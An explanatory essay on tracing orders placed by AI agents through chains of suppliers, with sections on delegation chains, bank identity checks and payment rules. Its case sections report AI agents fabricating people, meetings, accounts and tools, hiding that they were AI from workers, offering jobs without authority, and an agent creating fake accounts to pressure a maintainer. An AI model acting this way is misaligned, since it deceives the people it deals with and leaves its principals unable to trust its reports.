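# Tracing orders placed by AI agents through chains of suppliers and subcontractors

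## How an order can lose the name of the person behind it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as placing orders, with little step-by-step human direction. A user gives it a goal and a budget, and the software compares suppliers, fills in the forms and pays. Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, an introduction to the American law written for Stanford's CodeX centre, that an AI agent is not a legal entity and can neither enter an agreement in its own right nor bear liability. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, however, it can form a contract on behalf of its user.

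The AI agent places the order on behalf of a principal, which is either that user or the organisation the user works for. Tracing an order means working back from the goods to the principal and, if possible, to a human who can answer for the order. This takes one step for a purchase from a shop, but often takes several for custom manufacture, because the firm that accepts the order passes some or all of the work to others.

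The word "principal" comes from agency law, in which a principal authorises an agent to deal with third parties. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that software cannot fill the agent's role because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. They also argue that it is unclear who counts as the principal, because the companies that train, host and adapt the software shape its conduct along with the user. This matters a good deal for liability, but the difficulty is smaller for an order of goods, because someone pays for the goods and they are delivered to an address.

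### A bracket and five firms

Suppose a small firm that makes camera stands needs forty custom metal brackets. The purchasing manager gives the firm's AI agent a drawing, a maximum price and a date. The agent uploads the drawing to a sourcing service, an online business that takes orders for custom parts and finds someone else to make them. The service hires a workshop, which cuts and bends the metal, sends the brackets to a plating shop for a zinc coating, gets them back and books a carrier to take them to the firm.

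The camera-stand firm is the principal. An intermediary is any firm or person between the principal and the one who makes or delivers the goods. The sourcing service is an intermediary, and for the plating shop, so is the workshop. The order chain is the sequence of contracts from the first order to the final delivery. The end user is the person or organisation that finally receives and uses the goods. The firm is also the end user if it bolts the brackets to its own studio wall. If it sells the finished stand, the end user is a photographer whose name the firm may not know when it orders the metal.

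The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2000) draws finer distinctions for export licence applicants. It separates the purchaser, who makes the deal, from the intermediate consignee, who takes possession of the goods only to get them delivered, the ultimate consignee, who receives them abroad, and the end-user, who ultimately uses them. One company can be purchaser, ultimate consignee and end-user at once, but a forwarding agent is never the end-user. The broader word "intermediary" also covers firms that never touch the goods, such as the sourcing service in the bracket example.

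In the simplest version of the story, this is what each of the four hired firms knows.

| Firm | Buyer | Purpose | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing service | Account name and payment details | The drawing, metal and finish | Delivery address |
| Workshop | Only its own customer, the sourcing service | The drawing, metal and finish | Delivery address, for the carrier's label |
| Plating shop | Only its own customer, the workshop | The metal and the coating | Back to the workshop |
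| Carrier | The workshop, and whatever name is on the label | Size, weight and a short description | Delivery address |

A company late in the chain can know more than an earlier one. The carrier comes last but has a good address, while the plating shop, which handles the bare metal, has only the workshop's name. Nobody has told any of the four what the bracket is for. They also don't know that software placed the order unless the firm or its AI agent mentioned it.

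Sourcing services of this kind are an established business. On Xometry, an American marketplace, a buyer uploads a design file, software prices it by volume, process, material and location, and the work goes out to a network of 4,375 active suppliers, according to the company's annual report to investors, *Form 10-K*, for 2024. Existing accounts brought in 97% of marketplace revenue in the last quarter of that year, so the first firm in such a chain tends to know its customer, at least as an account. It may not know who or what is operating the account. Xometry defines "buyers" as individuals who have placed an order, with no separate category for an AI agent working through an employee's login.

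### Why firms do without the buyer's name

Part of the reason is convenience. Xometry's *Where are my parts manufactured?*, a help page for European customers, describes the attraction as "a single storefront for multiple manufacturing options". FACTUREE's *Frequently asked questions / FAQ* tells customers that they will have no contact with the production company and that their sole contractual partner is cwmk GmbH, the German service's legal entity, which simplifies communication. A workshop whose customer is the service can likewise make the part, send its invoice and get paid without needing the buyer's name.

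Resale and trade secrecy explain many of the other cases. A distributor that buys stock for its shelves may have no end user to name yet. One that already has customers has good reason not to name them, because the supplier could then sell to them directly. U.S. officials treat this secrecy as routine. An exporter must report the ultimate consignee of a shipment, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) describes three cases. In the most common, the foreign buyer uses the goods itself. In the second, the buyer is a reseller who refuses "for competitive reasons" to name its customers, even when the exporter asks. Asking shows due diligence, and the exporter then reports the buyer as the consignee and marks it as a reseller or distributor. In the third, the reseller gives only its customers' country, which the exporter reports as the final destination.

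Under the filing rule, the exporter must mark the missing information but can still ship the goods. For shipments that need an export licence, however, the consignee in the filing must be the one the licence names or permits. Private law, too, can let a buyer go unnamed. Agency law has long recognised the undisclosed principal, a buyer whose existence the seller never learns of.

Businesses can tolerate this because they settle most disputes one contract at a time. If the zinc peels, the firm complains to the sourcing service, the service to the workshop, and the workshop to the plating shop, so each needs only the name of the next company in the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, applies the same logic to AI agents that delegate work to one another. If A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C and cannot hold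 C liable. A claims against B, and B claims against C.

The arrangement works less well for problems other than a bill. Suppose the plating shop discovers that a contaminated bath has made a week's output brittle, and wants to warn whoever is about to hang a camera from one of the parts. The warning has to go back through the workshop and the service, and it stops at the first firm that has closed, lost its records or does not reply. A stranger hurt by a falling camera would find tracing the order even harder, because they have no contract with anyone in the chain. Writers on business ethics describe a related "many hands" problem, in which so many parties contributed to an outcome that no one individual is clearly responsible for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

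AI agents can add links at the buyer's end as well. The manager authorises one AI agent, which may authorise a second to collect quotes and a third to pay. This series of handovers is called a delegation chain. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" when such chains grow long, since nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit an agent several handovers away. They propose a design with set points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the human principal. The design would also keep an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom. Each agent would send signed proof of finished work back up to whoever hired it, which helps with checking the work, but a workshop that wants to know who is buying needs information passed down the chain.

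### Four handovers at 90%

Joined end to end, the two chains put the plating shop four handovers from the manager: manager to AI agent, AI agent to sourcing service, service to workshop, workshop to plating shop. Suppose that each handover passes on the buyer's identity 90% of the time, and that each does so independently of the others. The chance that the name reaches the plating shop is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

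or about 66%. A third of the orders arrive without the buyer's name, although no single handover drops more than one name in ten. Ten handovers at the same rate would bring the figure down to 35%. To get 90% of names through four handovers, each would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

The 90% is invented, and the assumption that omissions are independent is weaker still. Omissions tend to have shared causes. A customer may ask for confidentiality and every firm respects it, or several firms may use the same order form, which has no box for the original buyer. The name reaches the end on 90% of orders if every handover omits it from the same tenth, but on only 60% if the four handovers omit it from different tenths. A 90% rate at each handover can therefore produce an overall rate anywhere from 60% to 90%, including the 66% that independence gives.

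Company policy probably matters more than chance. A sourcing service that keeps its customers' names private withholds them on every order, so its rate of passing them on is zero. The product of all the firms' rates is then also zero, however careful the other firms are. The calculation also counts a false name as a success if each firm copies it faithfully.

An investigator may still be able to recover a name that never reached the plating shop, because every firm along the way has its own invoices. The investigator can trace the order from the plating shop to the workshop, then to the service, and finally to the firm and its manager. But the search can fail at any link if the firm there didn't keep the record or won't share it.

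Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Owns This Agent?* that AI agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they act through much the same accounts and networks and leave similar traces. But the affected party sees the agent's conduct and not the account behind it, while the company that hosts the AI model has logs tied to an account but no efficient way to find the right session among so many. Their example is a 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues think ordinary methods, such as platform records, financial trails and legal process, are sufficient for individual incidents. They worry about volume, because every incident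 needs its own investigation across several organisations. An order for goods should be easier to trace than most of the conduct they have in mind, since it leaves a payment and a delivery address.

### What finding the name would settle

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity to mean tying every AI action to some human principal. They liken it to the know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller's or bank's duty to establish who its customer is before dealing with them. They write that the law may or may not hold that human liable, but where it should, the person in charge must first be identified. How much remains to be done after that depends on how the order came about. Krook, writing on criminal responsibility, distinguishes a user who intends what the AI agent does, an AI agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction, and an anonymous user whose intent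 is unknown, and the same division is useful for an order for brackets.

In the simplest case, the AI agent does what its user asked. For example, a manager asks for forty brackets and forty arrive. Anyone who traces the order back to the manager has found the person who decided on it, and any remaining dispute is about the decision itself.

An AI agent can also go beyond the user's request and order four thousand items. Cheong and colleagues collect evidence that AI agents miss instructions more often as constraints multiply and the interaction gets longer. Chocron and colleagues add two other causes, badly configured tasks and stray text on a web page that redirects the software. Tracing such an order leads to a manager who never wanted it, and the manager's name settles little without a record of the instructions, which the seller does not normally have. Stern and Greenwood note that third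 parties may not know what the user told the AI agent and rely on what they can see of the agent. A court might therefore ask whether the seller reasonably believed that the order was authorized, and whether the customer accepted it afterwards.

Some AI agents have an operator nobody can find. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a hostile article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib software library, after he rejected its code. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's first-hand account, describes an AI agent "of unknown ownership" whose operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called it a "social experiment" and had given the agent its own accounts. The case involved no purchase, which would have left more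 to trace, and what little is known about the operator emerged because they chose to come forward.

From the workshop's side all of these look alike: a drawing, a quantity and a date.

### Four questions for any check

Banks, export offices and DNA sellers all check their customers, but for different reasons and under different rules. Four questions let us compare these checks as ways of tracing an order.

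1. Whom does the check identify? It may be an account, a company, a human being or only the AI agent. The sourcing service identifies an account in the camera-stand firm's name, which is some way short of the manager who gave the instruction.

2. Does that identity pass to the next firm? In the example it stops at the service, apart from whatever appears on the delivery label.

3. Who verifies it? A card payment that clears shows that the card works. It does not show who set the AI agent going. An agent credential, a digitally signed statement of which AI agent is acting, for whom and within what limits, raises the same question about whoever signed it.

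4. How long does the record last, and who may read it? The remedy that Chocron and colleagues propose depends on the answer. An authorised body would ask the model's host to search its logs for a narrow window of time, so that AI agents would not have to disclose their operators continuously. The search can succeed only while the host still has the logs, and the host would process only authorised requests with a legitimate basis. A plating shop with a brittle batch on its hands could not look up the buyer for itself.

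## AI agents that have already bought goods and hired people

The best-documented orders by AI agents come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI models real businesses to run and publishes the results. Since 2025 its agents have ordered tungsten cubes, tinned fish and more napkins than they needed, and have hired people to serve coffee and assemble a gym. The principal in these cases is known, because Andon Labs and its partners announced and funded the experiments. The cases are useful because they show how much a supplier or worker could see and what records the orders left.

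### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic let a copy of its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a starting balance and instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, over Slack.

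Claudius had instructions to buy from wholesalers and to pay Andon Labs by the hour for physical work such as restocking. Andon Labs was also the wholesaler, though Claudius did not know this, and the email tool Claudius used to contact suppliers could not send real emails. Every order therefore went to a company that knew Claudius had placed it. Andon Labs must have got the goods from somewhere, but a shop that sold it a tungsten cube would have seen an ordinary business customer.

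Claudius did badly as a shopkeeper, and the shop lost money. It quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk when someone asked for it, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. A worse fault for tracing payments was that, for a time, Claudius told customers to send their money to an account it had made up.

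Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, *Phase two* (2025), covers newer models, better tools and additional machines in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius could now compare suppliers in a web browser, but Anthropic deliberately gave it no means of paying, so that it always had to check with a human before a purchase. For tracing, I think that restriction matters more than the improvement in profits, because a supplier who later asked about an order could reach a person who had seen it before it was paid for.

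The second phase also put Claudius under another AI agent, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which said in its messages that all financial decisions needed its approval. Seymour Cash denied more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many as it denied. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A log can therefore show approval from an AI agent higher in the delegation chain even though that agent gave the request little scrutiny.

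Claudius was also an unreliable source on who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the new CEO, one employee convinced it, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a suggestion from a colleague, Mihir. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir was the actual CEO of the business, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

### Asking the AI agent who is responsible

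The published transcripts give suppliers who have a question about an order good reason to ask others as well as the sender.

On 31 March 2025 Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. After a real employee pointed this out, it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic's staff objected that software cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to the company's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with that team, which never took place, and explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic could not say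 what had triggered the episode.

The customers knew that Claudius was an AI. An outside supplier who saw only the messages would have had a contact name, a street address and a signed contract, all false. The invented meeting is also a problem for investigators, because it was in the same notes that Claudius used for real business.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) has more examples, from seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had taken over $14,000 from more than 500 users, but none of the AI agents running them had made a meaningful profit. A member of Andon Labs asked one of the agents, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model, who made sure that prices were fair. It described a pricing and finance team with four roles, which did not exist. When asked for names, it gave four, including Alex Martinez, the pricing lead, and Luis Gomez, the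 business analyst. The model's written reasoning shows that it had no names to give, and that it picked generic ones after noting that it should not fabricate real ones.

Another AI agent, built on GPT-5, claimed to have a program that filled a basket in the company's Amazon account and left a human to press the last button. The program did not exist, but when questioned, the agent gave its name and a list of its inputs. Andon Labs finds that nearly all the deception it has seen follows this pattern of software making something up to please a customer.

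In the same trials, a customer pretended to have a million dollars to spend on new language algorithms, and the AI agent drafted an email enquiry to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on behalf of "Vendings and Stuff, a B2B services company". It signed as "Operations Agent", which a reader at MIT could easily have taken for a job title. A human reviewer stopped the email before it was sent. It would have given the recipient a trading name but no hint that software had written it.

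An AI agent's own account of whom it acts for is therefore weak evidence. Investigators get better evidence from records the agent did not write, such as card payments, supplier invoices or the host's logs.

### A shop lease and a bread account

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to shops with outside suppliers. According to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026), it signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and told an AI agent called Luna to open a store there for less than $100,000, using the company's credit card. The shop was open by April. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that human attendants greeted customers and restocked shelves while Luna handled prices, stock and vendors.

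Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, answers a reader who asked for logs that separate human decisions from the software's. It says that most of the dozens of daily decisions happen without human input, and gives examples from one week: orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment, and changes to the staff rota. Broken tools and strategic doubts go to "the Board".

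A company that sold greeting cards to Luna could trace the payment to Andon Labs' credit card and the delivery to premises that Andon Labs rents. It could then easily identify the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, but neither of them may have chosen the greeting cards or known about them. That hardly matters for a disputed invoice, because Andon Labs is responsible for its credit card, but it would matter in a criminal case that depended on someone's intent.

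Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. An AI agent called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini, oversees hiring and inventory while people make the coffee, according to *The barista is human* (PBS, 2026), an Associated Press report. Mona had a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. Mona's actions therefore created records about the café at several organisations outside the experiment.

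Many of the orders were for goods nobody wanted. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. A wholesaler could not have told from the order form that 6,000 napkins were a mistake.

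Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. She told the Associated Press that Mona "completely forgets" old orders when they drop out of that window. The wholesalers' invoices are then a better record of the café's purchases than anything Mona could report.

Neither business has done well. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* gives early figures for Luna's shop of roughly $15,000 spent on stock against $2,000 in sales, and the shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as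 the café took in. The bakers and card publishers who supplied the businesses were still making ordinary commercial sales, even if the buyer was part of an experiment.

### When the order is for a person's time

A wholesaler that gets paid may not care who or what placed the order. Workers have more reason to care who or what hired them, because they need to know who owes them wages and who is responsible if they get hurt.

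Luna, Andon Labs' AI agent, hired two full-time workers for its shop, but the company is their formal employer, and they have guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Fortune, 2026). Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Because Andon Labs employs the shop's staff itself, payroll records link each of them to a legal person.

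Applicants had less information about who was hiring them. A colleague of the founders told Euronews (2026) that Mona advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn and interviewed by phone. Luna recruited in much the same way. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account, states that Luna didn't mention being an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring. Particle.news adds that it did disclose this when asked. Someone who got the job would soon have learned who the employer was, but someone turned down after a short call might never have found out that an AI had interviewed them.

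AI agents can also offer work that they have no authority to offer. In the second phase of Project Vend, after a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an Anthropic employee as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee told Claudius that it could not employ anyone, it replied that the CEO, meaning Seymour Cash, would have to approve the hire anyway. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence.

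The clearest case of one-off hiring involves Bengt, Andon Labs' office AI agent. According to Latent Space, which interviewed the founders, Bengt can spend money and use email, a terminal, a phone, a camera and the internet. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how Bengt, asked to assemble a gym, found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through the camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. Bengt did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. When Andon Labs called the worker, Vadim, afterwards, he said he had guessed he was dealing with an AI because the caller "sounded like a bot". He had no complaints, since the booking was easy and the pay was quick.

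Vadim guessed that an AI agent was calling him, but he didn't know on whose behalf. If a bench had collapsed on him, his useful leads would have been the booking, the payment and the address where he did the work, the same ones any casual worker has after a job for a stranger. Andon Labs regards the missing disclosure as a mistake and intends to have Bengt disclose both facts next time. That would be fairer to the worker, but he still wouldn't know whose AI agent it was.

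An AI model deceived a hired worker before any of these businesses existed. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a pre-release test in which the model told a worker hired online that it was not a robot.

Marketplaces built for such hiring have also existed since early 2026. On RentAHuman, people offer to do physical tasks and AI agents can book them. Workers there at least expect that the client may be software. Completed, paid jobs would be a better measure of the site's use than sign-up totals, which measure how many people are willing to work. Reece Rogers, a reporter, offered himself for hire and described the result in the Wired article *I Tried RentAHuman, Where AI Agents Hired Me to Hype Their AI Startups*. As the title suggests, the AI agents he met were acting for companies with something to promote. This is one person's experience, and publicity is unusual work because the client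 wants people to know its name.

### Fifteen businesses with their own bank accounts

In the shops, a human company visibly backed the credit card. In a trial that began on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave the software more of what a separate business would have. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, started five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, email, a browser and the ability to start further AI agents. The rules barred human help and unsolicited sales messages, and required easy refunds.

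The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to twelve sales and a combined loss of about $2,740. Anthropic's model made eleven of the sales. OpenAI's model made none but ranked first on profit because it lost the least, about $89 per business. Faisal also reports that OpenAI's model refused to accept websites' terms of service, which could hinder it as a buyer.

These businesses traded under names such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Nolan Drawing Office. A customer who wanted to complain had a website, an email address and a card statement. The statement is the strongest lead, because the payment can be traced to an account that someone had to open. The AI agents running these businesses sold to the public and could buy from others to fill orders. A supplier's customer would then be a small business run by software, and the person who ordered the funeral programmes would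 be one step further back in the chain.

The trial ran on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for autonomous companies. According to Slashdot, Andon Labs had announced in September that it was opening up its platform. As long as Andon Labs runs every business on the platform, a supplier who traces an order to the company has found the principal. Once other people run businesses there, Andon Labs may be only an intermediary, and the supplier needs it to identify the customer who started the AI agent.

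### Laboratory experiments

A company can also let a model order scientific work. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, a post OpenAI published in February 2026, describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with automated laboratories. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins from the working parts of cells without keeping the cells alive. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, Ginkgo's equipment ran them, and the model received the results for the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of producing the test protein had fallen by 40%.

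This order is about as easy to trace as an order can be. Ginkgo knew that a model was designing the experiments and which company had supplied the model, and the two companies had agreed on the work in advance. But a firm that sold Ginkgo a reagent dealt with Ginkgo as it would for any other project, and had no need to learn what had designed the experiment. Synthetic DNA is an exception among laboratory supplies, since many sellers screen both the sequence and the customer.

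Like the sourcing service in the bracket example, a laboratory that took experiment designs from the AI agents of many outside clients would hold the only records linking a reagent seller to whoever wanted the experiment.

### Personal agents and the user's own accounts

AI purchasing has moved well beyond experiments and into consumer products. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026 and open since 2 December to subscribers who pay $20 a month, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In October, CNA quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the company's competing product, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half. That figure counts people who set up an account, some of whom may never have bought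 anything through Muse.

The typical purchase is modest. Palazzolo's *Entertainment-Booking Startup Ande Raises $52 Million From Lightspeed, Redpoint* mentions restaurant reservations, Broadway tickets and sporting events as bookings that Muse and a rival called Instinct are supposed to handle. A theatre that sells a ticket this way has the user's account, and usually a payment card and an email address. It may not know that software made the booking. Whether it does depends on the payment system, and this issue is part of Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity.

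Orders like these are easier to trace to a person than most of Andon Labs' orders, because the account already belongs to a person. As with the brackets, the seller has no record of what the user asked for; with a Dot, only the user and OpenAI could have one. The account is also less reliable for tracing an order when people buy for an employer. Ande, the start-up in Palazzolo's report, books group dining, catering and events for companies, so the person giving the instruction, the company paying and the guests are all different.

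### Has a harmful order ever gone untraced?

There appears to be no public case in which an AI agent placed a harmful order for goods or labour and nobody ever found its principal. The closest Project Vend came to an unlawful order was a contract for onions. An employee asked the AI agent Claudius to lock in a price for a January delivery, and another agent, Seymour Cash, proposed terms for 400 lb at $0.65 a pound. Seymour Cash called it off after another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Everyone involved was on the same Slack channel, so it was clear who had made the request.

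Cases with real victims have so far involved conduct other than buying. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, came forward but stayed anonymous. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute described the test that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

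The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that set out to publish their experiments, and a person who wanted to stay hidden would not do so. Sellers can't easily supply the missing evidence. The theatre, the bread wholesaler and the greeting-card company all see an account and a payment, which look much the same whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. If a harmful order went untraced, the seller might well record it as ordinary fraud by an unknown customer.

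## Bank identity checks and registers of company owners

The payment for an order leads back to a bank, and the law requires banks to do know-your-customer checks. If the customer is a company, the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. A bank is therefore likely to have a more reliable name on file than the seller or the AI agent. Whether that name helps to trace an order depends on how carefully the bank checked it and how many intermediaries there are between the account holder and the person who wanted the goods.

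### Opening an account

An EU anti-money-laundering regulation that sets out banks' duties in detail takes effect on 10 July 2027, according to the law firm William Fry. Until then, banks in the EU follow national laws based on earlier directives. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also covers many other businesses, but one bank account for the camera-stand firm in the bracket example is enough to show how it works.

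The bank first records the firm's name, legal form, address, registration number and legal representatives. It then identifies the beneficial owners and records their dates of birth, home addresses, nationalities and identity document numbers. It verifies the firm's identity from documents or an approved form of electronic identification. It can choose its sources more freely when verifying the owners, but it must always compare what it has learned with the official register of company owners. It checks the firm and its owners against sanctions lists. If the purchasing manager will operate the account, the bank identifies her too and verifies that the firm has authorised her.

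The bank also has to understand what the account is for, which can include how much money will pass through it, where the money comes from and where it will go. The firm might tell the bank that it expects to spend €20,000 a month on metal parts and packaging, and the bank then checks the account's activity against that description. If payments jump to €200,000 a month and go to a chemicals trader, the bank should look more closely. If it suspects a crime, it must report this to the national financial intelligence unit, the public body that collects such reports. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer, or an outsider such as a supplier, that it has made a report.

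A bank that cannot complete these checks must turn the customer away or close the account. It must also update the information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for the rest, or sooner if it learns of a relevant change. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has yet to issue many of the details. Its *Consultation Paper on Draft RTS under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) covers the information banks should collect for standard, simplified and enhanced checks.

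American banks have a similar duty under the customer due diligence rule of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026) lists three changes to the rule that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026. The new rule would specify what a bank must obtain about each beneficial owner, confirm that the bank may ask for more, and make permanent an existing exemption, which spares banks from identifying the owners again whenever an existing customer opens another account. The changes partly concern owners' immigration status, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

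### Who counts as an owner

Finding the beneficial owner takes some arithmetic when one company owns another. Suppose that Anna owns 60% of a holding company, which in turn owns 50% of the camera-stand firm. Her indirect stake in the firm is

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30,

or 30%. The EU regulation sets the line at 25%, so Anna is a beneficial owner.

When someone owns shares through several chains of companies, the bank adds up the stakes from each chain. Ben owns the other 40% of the holding company, which gives him 0.40 × 0.50, or 20% of the firm. He also owns 20% of a second company, which holds the firm's remaining shares, and this adds 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. His total is also 30%, so the bank has to identify him as well as Anna.

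Multiplying ownership shares would miss some people who have power over a company, so the regulation also covers people who control it. Anna controls the holding company because she owns more than half of it. If it held only 30% of the camera-stand firm, her indirect stake would be 18%, but she would still count as a beneficial owner because she decides how the holding company votes its shares. Control can also come from other powers, such as a right to appoint most of the board. Sometimes nobody qualifies, such as when five unrelated partners own 20% each with no special rights. The bank then records that it found no beneficial owner and identifies the senior managers.

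Until now, EU countries have done this calculation in different ways, which is one reason for the new rules, according to William Fry. Deloitte Legal says German practice forbids multiplying stakes and looks for a controlling share at each level of the structure. The threshold is also changing from more than 25% to at least 25%, according to the law firm KG Legal. A company's official owners can therefore change in 2027 even if nobody buys or sells a share.

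Bank identity checks and ownership registers don't identify the person who decided to buy brackets. Anna may live in another country and not know that the firm needs any. The purchasing manager gave the AI agent its instructions, but she owns no shares, and the bank has her name only if she has authority over the account.

### The payment chain starts again at each firm

The bracket order involves at least four payments, because each firm pays the ones it hires. The workshop's bank can tell an investigator a lot about the workshop and its owners, but it has never dealt with the camera-stand firm and has no reason to know of it.

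International payment standards draw the same boundaries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, revised its Recommendation 16 in June 2025 and expects the change to make it clearer who is sending and receiving money (FATF, 2025). The payment chain begins at the institution that takes the payer's instructions and ends at the one that holds the recipient's account or hands over cash (Mayer Brown, 2025). When the sourcing service pays the workshop, a new chain begins with the service as the payer. Every payment for the brackets can therefore carry correct and complete information without any bank having a record that connects the payments.

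Payment messages also contain very little about the goods. The payments company Cregis, in *FATF Revised Recommendation 16*, lists names, account numbers or transaction references, country and town, and a year or date of birth. A payer can usually add a note, but "invoice 4417" identifies the goods only to someone with access to the invoice. According to Mayer Brown, when institutions offset many customers' payments against one another and settle only the difference, the settlement need not carry information about the underlying payments, although the rule still applies to each of those payments.

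Countries have until the end of 2030 to prepare for the revised standard, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026). In the United States, FinCEN has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal that would have required institutions to collect and pass on identifying details for smaller cross-border transactions than they must now, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

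Another duty in the EU regulation comes closer to identifying the person behind an order. If a customer makes a transaction on behalf of other people, or for their benefit, the bank must identify those people. This would apply if a man used his own account to pay for something with a friend's money. It probably wouldn't apply to the sourcing service, which buys the brackets in its own name and sells them on. Even if it did, the duty covers only human beings, so the bank wouldn't have to identify a corporate buyer such as the camera-stand firm.

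For a few expensive purchases, the authorities learn who bought what. The regulation requires dealers to report sales of cars for €250,000 or more, and of boats and aircraft for €7.5 million or more, when the buyer wants them for non-commercial use. No one has to report an order for forty brackets, and the workshop, unlike a bank or many suppliers of synthetic DNA, has no general routine for checking who its customers are.

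### Researchers ask for anonymous companies

A rule that requires identification is useful only if firms follow it. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms do by posing as customers seeking shell companies, which have no real business but can own assets and hold bank accounts. Under FATF standards, it must be possible to trace such a company to its real owners, and the firms that set up companies for clients are supposed to ask who those clients are.

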